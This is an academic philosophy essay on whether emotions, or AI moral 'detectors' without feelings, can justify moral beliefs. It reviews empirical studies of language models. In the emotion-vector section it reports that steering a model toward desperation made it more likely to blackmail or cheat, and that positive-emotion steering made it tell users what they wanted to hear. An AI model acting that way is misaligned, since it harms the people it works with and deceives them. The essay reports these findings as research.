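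Lyons argues in *Unconscious Evidence* that unconscious beliefs can serve as evidence if they belong to the person, but not if they belong only to a subsystem of her mind. On this view, Ruth's unspoken belief that the manager dislikes Daniel could be part of her evidence, while an early stage in the processing of sounds could not. It is harder to say whether the state that registered the sneer belongs to Ruth or only to a subsystem.

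### Does it take feeling to represent value?

Feeling might also matter because an unfelt state cannot represent wrongness. If Ruth's unfelt reaction did not represent the remark as wrong, it could hardly support her belief the way a perception of wrongness would.

Some accounts of how emotions represent value give feeling a small role. According to Jesse Prinz, each emotion registers a characteristic pattern of bodily changes. Fear, for example, represents danger because the pattern it registers reliably occurs when there is danger. He compares emotions to the beeps of a car's radar detector. A beep represents police radar because police radar reliably causes it and the detector is designed to beep when police radar is present, even though the beep does not describe radar.

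*The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* objects that the beep could have stood for anything, whereas the feel of an emotion seems naturally suited to a particular value. It would be very strange for feelings of disgust to present things as beautiful. One explanation is that disgust motivates us to avoid things, which is the wrong way to respond to beauty. The article tests this explanation with a thought experiment about emotionally inverted creatures, whose feelings are separated from their usual motivations and whose disgust presents things as beautiful. Pairing disgust with beauty still seems unnatural. We too may have feelings without their usual motivations, since readers can pity Anna Karenina without being moved to help her.

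The article uses this to argue against the theory that emotions are perceptions of value. If the theory is true, it should explain why feelings suit the values they represent. The explanation must appeal either to features of an emotion that bear on what it represents or to features that do not, and the argument's premises are that neither kind will work. The most promising reply, which the article also explores, is that an emotion's feel helps determine what it represents, somewhat as a picture's look helps determine what it depicts.

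If this reply is correct, an unfelt state cannot represent wrongness in the way indignation does, but it may still do so in another way. The article grants that people can represent the same value without any bodily change, since they do so whenever they simply believe that something has it. Priya's belief represents the remark as wrong even though it comes with no emotion. An arbitrary state can also support a belief. The beep of a radar detector is arbitrary, but a driver who knows what it indicates has good reason to believe that the police are nearby.

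One could reply that Priya knows what wrongness is only because she has felt guilt or indignation on other occasions. Feeling would then be necessary for having the concept of wrongness, but it would not follow that feeling justifies her belief about this remark.

### Which internalists require feeling?

Emotional dogmatists have to say that an unfelt emotion cannot justify a belief in the way they describe, but other internalists need not. Smithies (2023), in *Replies to Feldman, Greco, and Malmgren*, reports that Richard Feldman accepts phenomenalism about evidence, roughly the view that evidence depends on conscious experience, but rejects Smithies's version of accessibilism. Daniel Greco (not the John Greco who wrote about Norman) accepts accessibilism but rejects phenomenalism.

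Mentalism also allows states that nobody feels to justify beliefs. Byrne, in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K*, points out that a mentalist could treat a person's evidence as what she knows, and knowing as a mental state. Justification would then depend only on mental states, which need not be conscious. This view is awkward for most internalists because the deceived Ruth, who hallucinates the meeting, knows less than the original Ruth and so would have less evidence. Feldman and Conee's evidentialism avoids that problem, and Berger and colleagues think it is at least initially compatible with unconscious evidence.

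| View | Must the emotion be felt? | Must the thinker be conscious at all? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dogmatism | Yes, if the emotion is to justify the belief | Yes |
| Smithies's theory | No | Yes |
| Accessibilism without phenomenalism | No | Only if access requires consciousness |
| Evidentialism | No | Only if evidence must be conscious, as Feldman thinks |
| Reasons view | No | Only if awareness of reasons must be conscious |

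For accessibilists, the answer depends on what access is. Block calls a state "access conscious" if it is poised for direct control of thought and action. An unconscious duplicate of Ruth has such states. If someone asked her why the remark was wrong, she would say that the manager had humiliated Daniel for asking an honest question, and she would withdraw the charge on learning that the two men enjoy trading insults. The duplicate has access if access is the ability to use information in this way, but not if it is the kind of introspective knowledge that Smithies describes. An accessibilist who requires that knowledge needs to explain why being able to use, report and revise her reasons is not enough.

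## Would a reliable AI value detector without feelings have justified moral beliefs?

An unconscious duplicate of Ruth would differ from her only in feeling nothing. An AI system that judges acts might also have no beliefs, lack the concept of wrongness, or be unable to give any reason for its verdicts. To keep these differences apart, we can imagine four value detectors, which are systems whose outputs indicate whether an act or situation has an evaluative property. Each receives a transcript of Ruth's meeting and outputs the verdict that the manager's remark was wrong.

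- The classifier turns a description of an act into a score and labels the act "wrong" if the score is high enough. It does nothing else.
- The plain adviser explains that the remark was wrong because the manager humiliated Daniel for asking an honest question. It withdraws this verdict if someone shows it that the two men enjoy trading insults.
- The affective adviser does the same, but it also has functional affect. When it reads the remark, an internal state makes it look more closely at how Daniel reacted and recall similar cases, much as indignation might in a person.
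- The sentient adviser is like the affective adviser, except that it feels its indignation.

Suppose all four are right about 95% of acts in whatever range of situations a reliabilist considers relevant, and that only the sentient adviser has any conscious experiences.

### Do these systems have beliefs?

The detector can have justified moral beliefs only if it has beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that most leading theories of belief do not require consciousness. On one popular theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. On another, interpretationism, a system has beliefs if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent who has them.

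Their main example is a program that combines a language model with a written memory and the ability to plan. In a simulated town, one such program had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the residents and asked what they would like to do at the party. This behaviour is hard to explain without attributing to the program a goal and some beliefs about the town.

The plain adviser could qualify in the same way. Suppose its goal is to help people treat each other well. After reading the transcript, it suggests that Ruth speak to Daniel and declines to help the manager write a similar joke for the next meeting. Both actions make sense if it believes the remark was wrong.

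The classifier has no goals and does nothing with its scores. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some versions of interpretationism might count even thermometers as believers. Daniel Dennett avoids this by attributing beliefs to a system only when doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. We can explain the classifier perfectly well as an artefact that assigns scores, so its output is probably no more a belief than a thermometer's reading is.

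Other theories make it harder to credit the advisers with beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that belief involves dispositions to have conscious experiences as well as to act and think. On his view, the plain adviser would be at best a borderline believer. Smithies, who ties belief to conscious judgement, would have to say that it has no beliefs at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could know that they had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. This is plausible, but a follower of Smithies could say that we would be assuming that the aliens were conscious.

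Whether existing language models behave like believers is partly an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many differently worded questions. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is secretly the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. If *z* is the model's degree of belief, their formula for the chance that it says yes to decision *j* is

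logit Pr(yes to *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) is log[*x*/(1 − *x*)] and α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* are constants for that prompt. The idea is that a model that thinks a patient is probably ill should give a high probability of illness and should also be more willing to order a test.

For the most capable models, the researchers could infer *z* from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest. Given two cases, they predicted the order of the answers correctly roughly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable.

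None of the cases was moral. A similar study could ask a model whether the remark was wrong, whether the manager owes Daniel an apology and whether Ruth should complain, and see whether one number predicts all the answers. An interpretationist would take a good result as evidence that the model has moral beliefs, but it would not persuade someone who thinks belief requires consciousness. Smolin and Wilder do not try to settle that dispute.

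They also found that a model's inferred beliefs can change substantially as it reasons, so it may sometimes be better to attribute a belief to one running copy of a model than to the model in general. This matters for justification because the considerations that support the adviser's verdict about Daniel may appear only in the conversation about him.

### Can a system that feels nothing have the concept of wrongness?

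To believe that the remark was wrong, the adviser also needs the concept of wrongness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an unconscious robot could in principle have moral concepts. For her, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately. This standard may still be demanding, because someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary, and someone with moral concepts should be able to tell moral rules from conventions.

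The plain adviser could meet this standard. It can distinguish humiliating a colleague from breaking the office dress code, and it can reason that if the remark was wrong, the manager should apologise. The classifier can only label descriptions of acts "wrong", so it probably lacks the concept of wrongness even though its labels are very accurate.

A neo-sentimentalist, who understands wrongness in terms of the emotions that acts merit, may object that the adviser lacks the concept too. Semler discusses a version of this objection by Rodogno, who thinks we cannot use the concept of wrongness correctly until we have learned when certain emotions are appropriate. Rodogno compares it to the concept of redness. A blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light from anything she touches could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks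 she could not grasp the connections between colours and moods, such as calmness, because those connections depend on what the colours look like. Similarly, a system without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means.

Semler replies that it is too strict to deny the blind woman the concept of redness just because she cannot make some of the inferences. She could also learn that blue calms people, and even what happens in their brains when it does. We should not assume that an unfeeling system would misuse the word "wrong", since an unconscious duplicate of a human would use it just as we do.

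The last reply works against Rodogno, because Semler takes her account of concepts from him. It works less well against a sentimentalist who thinks that having a concept takes more than using it well. But such a sentimentalist still has to explain why each person who has the concept must have felt the emotions. The blind woman can talk about redness partly because other people see it, and the adviser could likewise have learned the word "wrong" from the writings of people who felt guilt and indignation. Perhaps there would be no concept of wrongness if nobody had ever felt anything, but it would not follow that the adviser lacks the concept.

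If the sentimentalist insists that each individual must have felt moral emotions to have beliefs about wrongness, the plain adviser has no such beliefs for process reliabilism to count as justified.

Véliz demands less. She thinks competent moral agents need some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though they need not have experienced every kind. Semler doubts that even human moral understanding depends much on experience. We understand why it might be wrong to harm an octopus, she says, although we cannot imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer. This example is not decisive, because we have all suffered in some way. Semler acknowledges that the people in her examples are generally conscious and that nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness. She falls back on the claim that those who think consciousness is necessary should explain why.

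Her conclusion concerns the capacities needed for moral agency, which include responding to moral reasons and understanding why acts are wrong. A justified moral belief may require less. A small child can be justified in believing that mockery is wrong even if she cannot explain why.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) similarly argue that understanding and applying principles of justice does not require sentience. They also argue that a system could even act *from* these principles if it would keep to them when breaking them was convenient. They do not think current systems have the full capacity for a sense of justice, and they doubt that a language model on its own ever will.

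Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that to have an ethics of its own, an AI system would have to derive moral principles, intend to follow them and revise them when they conflict. Lu denies that current language models can derive moral principles. A system that reliably gives correct moral verdicts by following fixed rules or mappings from its designers shows only "moral conformity". Lu compares it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by searching huge numbers of moves and scoring them with functions that people had designed. Lu's standard is too high for justified belief, since Ruth could be justified in believing that humiliating people is wrong even if she learned it from her parents and never derived the principle herself.

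### Do language models have functional affect?

Engineers have already built simple mechanisms like those of the affective adviser. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe programs that keep emotionally significant memories for longer, and robots that become more cautious as their batteries run down. They use "artificial emotion" for emotion states that play a part in a system's representations and decisions, and they say that having such states does not directly imply that the system feels emotions as people do.

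Language models seem to acquire something similar by learning from human writing. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, including "guilty" and "indignant", they asked the model to write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion, without using the word itself. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions to get an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

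These emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. In a message saying they had taken Tylenol for back pain, the researchers changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous, and the vectors' activity changed too.

The vectors also influence what the model does. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score based on its choices. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping someone to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. In other tests, adding the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to resort to blackmail or to cheat at its task.

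Studies of other models have found similar results. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that shifted a model's internal activity towards joy or anger. Three raters, who did not know which was which, agreed that the tone of its writing had changed as intended, although the angry version was mostly garbled profanity. According to *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), similar interventions changed the behaviour of nine small models.

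There is good evidence that emotion-like representations affect what language models do, but it is less clear whether this amounts to functional affect. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) points out that the evidence does not yet show the coordinated changes in appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act that are typical of emotions. The affective adviser has some of these by stipulation.

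It is also unclear whose emotion a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors are active whether the emotion belongs to the AI assistant, the user or a character in a story. If the "indignant" vector became active as a model read the transcript of Ruth's meeting, it might represent only that Ruth was indignant, just as a novelist can describe an indignant character while feeling calm. The vectors also tend to track whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words. The researchers found no lasting emotional state, though they say their method could have missed one.

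A reliabilist would also ask how often a model's functional emotions are fitting. The "angry" vector was active when the model refused to design features that would exploit children, which looks like fitting anger. But the researchers only observed the vector here, so they did not show that it caused the refusal. In another experiment, adding vectors for positive emotions such as "happy" and "loving" made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Like a good mood in a person, such a state could make an AI adviser too lenient about a user's conduct.

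Zare argues that emotion representations, unlike beliefs, can only be appropriate or inappropriate, not accurate or inaccurate. This contrast is less sharp if indignation is fitting exactly when the act it targets is wrong, because any facts about which acts are wrong would then also be facts about when indignation is fitting. But none of these studies measured how often the models' emotion-like states were fitting.

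The studies are not evidence that the models feel anything either. Sofroniew and colleagues say that they do not address whether AI systems could have subjective experience. Representing a customer's anger helps a model predict what he will write next, so we would expect a model trained on human writing to contain such representations whether or not it had feelings.

### What each account implies

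None of the philosophers who set out these accounts discusses the four systems. The table's second column gives conditions they state, and the verdicts in the other columns are inferences from those conditions. "Silent" means the account leaves open whether the system's belief is justified. All the verdicts assume that the system has moral beliefs, which is doubtful for the classifier.

| Account | Stated condition | Classifier (inferred) | Plain adviser (inferred) | Affective adviser (inferred) | Sentient adviser (inferred) |
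|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dogmatism | An emotion justifies a value belief by how it feels | Silent | Silent | Silent | Justified, unless something defeats the justification |
| Reasons view | An emotion supports a moral belief only through the reasons for the emotion; people can also form justified value judgements without emotion (Deonna and Teroni) | Not justified | Justified, if it can be aware of reasons without being conscious | Justified, on the same condition | Justified |
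| Emotional reliabilism | Emotional experience justifies value beliefs if and only if forming them on that basis is reliable (Harrison) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Justified, if its emotion-based beliefs are reliable |
| Process reliabilism | A belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it (Goldman's theory in its simplest form) | Justified | Justified | Justified | Justified |
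| Emotional competence | The emotion must come from emotional skill (Carter) or emotional learning (Harrison) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Justified, if it has the skill or has learned |
| General competence | The belief must manifest a competence (Sosa) | Justified, if its accuracy counts as a competence | Justified | Justified | Justified |

Emotional reliabilism is a view about beliefs based on emotional experience. The plain adviser has no such beliefs, so its 95% accuracy neither meets nor fails the condition. The affective adviser has states that function in some ways like emotions, but it does not experience them. An emotional reliabilist could extend the account to cover unfelt emotions, and might have little reason not to, since reliabilists do not think that the feel of an emotion matters in itself. But this would be a new account, and it still would not apply to the plain adviser.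 Of the two reliabilist accounts, only process reliabilism in general can count an unfeeling system's moral beliefs as justified.

Even the sentient adviser's overall accuracy does not show that it satisfies emotional reliabilism. Suppose it makes 80 judgements by reasoning and 20 by relying on its indignation. If all 80 reasoned judgements and 15 of the others are true, it is right 95% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time when it relies on indignation. Process reliabilists would also have to decide whether to assess its reasoning and its indignation separately.

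Lyons comes closest to saying whether an unfeeling system could have justified beliefs, since he allows unconscious duplicates to have justified perceptual beliefs. His theory is harder to apply to an AI system's moral beliefs because it requires both learning and innate constraints. Training is a kind of learning, but it is unclear whether anything in a neural network counts as an innate constraint. The adviser's verdict also depends on what it believes about the manager and Daniel, so it may not be a basic belief anyway.

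Emotional dogmatism implies, oddly, that the sentient adviser's indignation would give its moral beliefs some justification even if they were no more accurate than guesses. The theory provides no justification for the plain adviser's beliefs, however accurate they are, though they could still be justified in some other way. Huemer would probably deny that they could if nothing can seem to be the case to an unconscious system, because he traces all justification back to how things seem.

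On the reasons view, the plain adviser is in much the same position as Ruth's unemotional colleague Priya, except that Priya was conscious of what she heard. The adviser's justification also depends on whether the reasons it gives are the ones that led to its verdict. Suppose it says that the manager humiliated Daniel, but it would have condemned the remark anyway because it condemns almost anything a manager says to a subordinate. It would then have a good reason for its belief but not base the belief on it, so the belief would lack doxastic justification.

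This worry is realistic. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite studies showing that a language model's written reasoning does not always cause what it does next. They add that we can test machines in ways we cannot test people. We could give the adviser the same transcript with the mockery removed, or with a colleague in place of the manager, and see when its verdict changes. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to find out which considerations influenced it. We may therefore learn more about the real grounds of the adviser's verdict than about the grounds of Ruth's.

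Among the competence accounts, Carter's account of emotional justification and Harrison's account apply only to beliefs based on emotions, but Sosa's general account can cover unemotional abilities, including the plain adviser's. Anyone who requires the ability to be learned must also decide whether training counts as learning and whether an exact copy of a trained system has itself learned anything.

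### Is the system like Norman?

If the classifier has beliefs at all, they are like those of Norman the clairvoyant. It has only the label "wrong" and no access to what supports that label.

Goldman could say that Norman had a reliable way of reasoning available that would have led him to give up his belief. But Goldman's condition allows the classifier's beliefs to be justified because the classifier is too simple to reason. Someone who thinks Norman's belief is unjustified is unlikely to think the classifier's beliefs are any more justified.

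The plain adviser is much less like Norman. It can point to the mockery, which is what made the remark wrong, and it would change its verdict if it learned that Daniel had enjoyed the joke. But if it makes up its reasons after reaching a verdict, its belief may be no better justified than Norman's, even though it sounds far more reasonable.

Suppose the plain adviser's developers now show it evidence that 950 of its last 1,000 verdicts were right. It can reason that its verdicts are usually right and that it judged the remark to be wrong, so the remark was probably wrong. This gives it a perspective on its own reliability, which internalists say Norman lacks. The classifier cannot use the same evidence, because it can only score descriptions of acts.

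The adviser also needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 acts were wrong, and it correctly judged 95% of both the wrong acts and the others. It condemned 95 wrong acts and 45 others, so only about 68% of its condemnations were true, even though 95% of its judgments were correct. A reliabilist who assesses its condemnations separately might conclude that its belief about the remark is not justified.

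Even a good record would not give the adviser immediate justification. The adviser's belief would depend on its justification for trusting the record, just as a blindsight patient's belief does when she learns that her guesses are usually right. The developers also had to make their own moral judgements to count 950 of the adviser's verdicts as correct, so the record could not end the regress of moral justification. On Smithies's theory, the record would not help an unconscious adviser, because such an adviser could have no justified beliefs about the record either.

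Ruth could use a track record in the same way. If she knew that the classifier was nearly always right when it labeled something wrong, its score would give her good reason to believe that the remark was wrong, even if the classifier had no beliefs.

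## If the detector is accurate, what would justification add?

Ruth could rely on the classifier's record much as people rely on a thermometer's. A thermometer has no beliefs, but if you know it has always been accurate, you are justified in believing its reading.

### Instruments and witnesses

Suppose Ruth had missed the meeting and Priya told her that the remark was wrong. Philosophers disagree about how far relying on Priya resembles relying on a thermometer. On a view usually traced to David Hume, Ruth needs evidence that people like Priya tend to be right about such things, just as she needs evidence that the thermometer works. Thomas Reid thought that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason for doubt, because we naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe one another. A value detector does not obviously have a natural tendency to tell the truth, so Reid's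 argument gives Ruth little reason to trust one before she knows its record.

Richard Moran's 2005 paper "Getting Told and Being Believed" argues that someone who tells you something gives you her word and takes responsibility for its truth, as well as providing evidence. If Priya misleads Ruth, Ruth can blame her, but it would make no sense to blame a thermometer for a wrong reading. The classifier, which only attaches labels to acts, is clearly an instrument. The plain adviser is more like a witness, because it gives reasons and withdraws mistaken verdicts. But it probably can't take responsibility for anything, and if it can't, Ruth should treat its verdict as a reading, even if the wording is conversational.

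Jennifer Lackey thinks that a good witness need not believe what she says. She imagines a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because it is her job. Her pupils seem to learn that humans evolved, although she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that the reliability of a speaker's statements matters more than her beliefs. If so, Ruth could learn from the plain adviser even if Smithies is right that an unconscious system has no beliefs. A critic might reply that the pupils' knowledge really comes from biologists, who do believe in evolution. A language model may also pass on what other people know, but it couldn't have done so here, because nobody had written down a verdict on the manager's remark.

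People may also trust a detector on poor grounds. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, worry that people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. They cite evidence that more capable models currently tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who trusts a model because it is intelligent may therefore trust it correctly but for a bad reason, and she will misplace her trust when she meets an equally intelligent model without that training.

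### What a good record tells the user

Even a user who knows a detector's record can misjudge how much to trust a particular verdict. In this invented example, a detector classifies 10,000 acts, of which 2% are wrong. It gets 95% of the wrong acts and 95% of the permissible ones right.

| | Verdict "wrong" | Verdict "permissible" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acts | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Permissible acts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
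| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 acts it condemns are wrong, which is about 28%. By contrast, about 99.9% of its "permissible" verdicts are true. In general, if *b* is the share of acts that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong acts that the detector condemns, and *t* the share of permissible acts that it clears, the share of its condemnations that are true is

*bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*)].

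In the developers' test of the plain adviser, one act in ten was wrong, and with the same error rates about 68% of condemnations were true. A record from one setting can therefore be a poor guide to another, even if the detector's error rates are the same in both. If only 2% of acts are wrong, the detector would have to clear about 99.9% of permissible acts, instead of 95%, for 95% of its condemnations to be true.

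The detector's condemnations are more likely to be true if Ruth asks only about acts she already suspects are wrong. If half of those acts are wrong, 95% of the condemnations will be true. But someone who runs the detector over every message sent in the office will mostly accuse innocent people.

### Checking a moral record

You can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice and seeing whether it shows zero. It is much less clear how to check a value detector, because nobody has a set of acts whose wrongness they can establish without making moral judgements.

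Using the detector to check itself will not work. Jonathan Vogel imagines a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Whenever it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, notes that the gauge reads "full", and infers that the gauge was right on that occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is a bad way to test a gauge, because a broken one would pass too. Vogel uses the case against reliabilism, which seems to allow each of Roxanne's steps if the gauge is reliable. Ruth would be making the same mistake if she accepted a thousand of the detector's verdicts, counted each as correct, and concluded that the detector had a perfect record.

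Some versions of this mistake are less obvious. Suppose developers train a detector on one group's moral judgements and then test it on further judgements by the same group. A good result shows that the detector has learned how the group judges, but not whether the group is right.

Experience may not correct the group either. Antti Kauppinen points out that moral judgements lack the kind of feedback that corrects other judgements. Someone who wrongly thinks a punishment was just may never encounter anything that shows her the mistake. Other people can object, but their objections are also moral judgements, which may be mistaken too.

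Agreement with human judges is still some evidence of accuracy, provided the judges are fairly reliable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the judges are right in 80% of cases and the detector agrees with them in 95%. The detector's accuracy then lies between 75%, if the judges are right in every disagreement, and 85%, if they are wrong in every one. Yet it scores 95% on the test, while a detector that was always right would score only 80%. The developers might well reject the perfect detector in favour of the less accurate one.

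Developers of a moral detector have no detector already known to be accurate to check it against, and the first makers of thermometers had the same problem. They could use fixed points, such as melting ice, and see whether different instruments agreed. The moral equivalent of a fixed point might be a case so clear that only a sceptic would dispute it, such as humiliating a child for fun. Agreement between people with very different upbringings could also help, since they are less likely to share the same prejudices. These checks should give developers some justification for trusting a detector in easy cases, but much less in disputed cases, where people are most likely to want its help.

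### What the evaluations measure

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues think such comparisons are usually a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, leaving no agreed truth to measure against. They prefer to ask whether a model's verdicts are reasonable, consistent and backed by good reasons.

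That may be a sensible standard for an adviser in a diverse society, but it does not measure how often the verdicts are true, which is what a reliabilist needs to know. If one model's verdict is that the remark was wrong and another's is that it was permissible, both verdicts may be reasonable, but they cannot both be true. A model whose verdicts are all reasonable could therefore be right only half the time.

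Studies of agreement between models and people can also make models look more accurate than they are. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two older models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlation was high, so the models' ratings tended to rise and fall with people's. But the ratings themselves clearly differed in 52 of the situations. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations, while the human averages took 57 values.

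In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that some such failures come from badly chosen questions. In one scenario from an earlier study, a person "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", which may confuse people too. They collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios from 727 US adults and compared them with the answers of four models, including a version of GPT-5. Their findings all concern agreement. Models agreed better with people when the scenarios were clear, and could predict fairly well how much people would disagree, but were poor at estimating how far their own ratings were from people's.

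The largest recent test of moral reasons is *MoReBench* (2025). For 1,000 moral dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, such as identifying a relevant consideration or explaining how it bears on the others. They weighted each criterion by importance, and a language model checked which criteria a response met. The intermediate reasoning of 14 models met, on average, 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about logically integrating the considerations.

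To check that the benchmark did not favour either answer to a dilemma, its designers had two groups of experts write high-quality analyses of 30 of the cases, arguing for opposite conclusions. The groups' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. This neutrality is good in a test of reasoning, but it means that a high score is no evidence that the conclusion is true.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. Its experts wrote lists of criteria, while the models wrote open-ended analyses, which may omit considerations the models could have named. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria too, and measured how much of the experts' lists the models' criteria captured in 100 cases.

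| Model | Score for open-ended analysis | Experts' criteria captured by the model's own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

They also argue that many of the experts' criteria were too specific and broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the criteria to be more general, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Two of the models being tested helped revise the test, which is awkward, though neither gained much more than the average. The revised criteria may also be easier, since Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on them. Zhu and Lazar add that without a human comparison, nobody can say whether a score of 60% is good or bad. The experts' scores of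 0.53 and 0.55 are a rough comparison, and they suggest that good human reasoning also falls well short of a perfect score, at least in analyses of about 500 words.

There is decent evidence that models can list the considerations that matter. But a model can list them without basing its verdict on them, and Snoswell and colleagues found no paper that checked whether models based their verdicts on the reasons they stated.

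*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers placed short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions and looked at how the models' answers changed. In cases with a clearly preferable action, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose it by more than 30% on average. Part of this effect came from adding any text, because neutral and pleasant passages also made this model's answers worse. Still, a model of the same name captured 81.2% of the experts' criteria, so a model may list good considerations and still give unstable verdicts. GPT-4.1 was steadier, with no significant effect on two of the three sets of questions.

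Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a later test in which irrelevant material hardly affected capable models' ability to identify the morally relevant features of a case. This is encouraging, but it again concerns what models identify rather than what their verdicts depend on. The wording of a question can also matter. Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025) reports that models tend to answer "no" more often than "yes" in moral dilemmas. A detector with this habit might answer "no" both when asked whether the manager's remark was wrong and when asked whether it was permissible, giving opposite verdicts on the same remark.

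### Is a true verdict enough?

Suppose that, despite these difficulties, Ruth has an accurate detector. A process reliabilist will say that if the detector has beliefs, its reliability already justifies them. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what justification would add to that reliability. Internalists can say that something is still missing, but they need to explain why anyone should want it.

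A well-known argument suggests that reliability adds nothing to a true belief either, because the value of having the truth appears to "swamp" the value of having got it reliably. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates remarks that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as a man who knows the way. Linda Zagzebski compares a true belief to a good espresso, which tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Similarly, if the remark was wrong, Ruth's belief that it was wrong seems no better for having come from a reliable detector than from a lucky guess.

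Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson reply that someone who gets a true belief from a reliable source is more likely to have true beliefs in the future, because she can usually use the source again. This gives Ruth a good reason to prefer the detector to a coin, but it seems to show the value of the detector rather than of today's belief.

A better reply is that Ruth can't start by assuming the verdict is true. She has to decide whether to believe it, and evidence that the detector is reliable helps her decide. On this reply, justification matters because it helps us get true beliefs, much as an espresso machine's reliability matters to someone who hasn't yet tasted the coffee. This explains why Ruth's own justification matters, but it leaves open whether she has any reason to want the detector to be justified too.

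### Unfamiliar cases

Justification might help a system do better in unfamiliar cases. For example, a company might automatically display every employee's mistakes on a screen in the canteen. A classifier that has learned to associate wrongness with insulting words may not flag this, because the screen shows only accurate figures. A system that condemned the manager's remark because it humiliated Daniel might recognise that the screen humiliates people too.

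Lazar argues that we cannot trust a system in unfamiliar situations unless its moral judgements make sense together. To test this kind of coherence, he and two colleagues wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each describing a somewhat better outcome than the last, and made models choose between these and other statements. A coherent model should choose a statement more often as the outcome it describes gets better. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model that had not been through the later stages of training. The best models seemed less coherent on subjects further from that training, though Lazar and his colleagues have not yet tested whether this distance explains the difference.

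In such cases, Ruth wants a detector that is reliable across a wider range of situations. Coherence helps only if it makes true verdicts more likely, and a thoroughly prejudiced system could also be coherent. But nobody can measure a detector's accuracy in situations that have not yet arisen. Knowing why it got familiar cases right may be the best available evidence of how it will do in new ones, so Ruth has reason to care about the grounds of its verdicts even if she ultimately wants only reliability.

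### Defeaters

A justified believer should also change her mind when she learns something that undermines her belief, but responding to such information does not always require justification. If the transcript also says that Daniel and the manager enjoy trading insults, even the classifier may give the remark a lower score, as long as its training included enough cases of friendly teasing.

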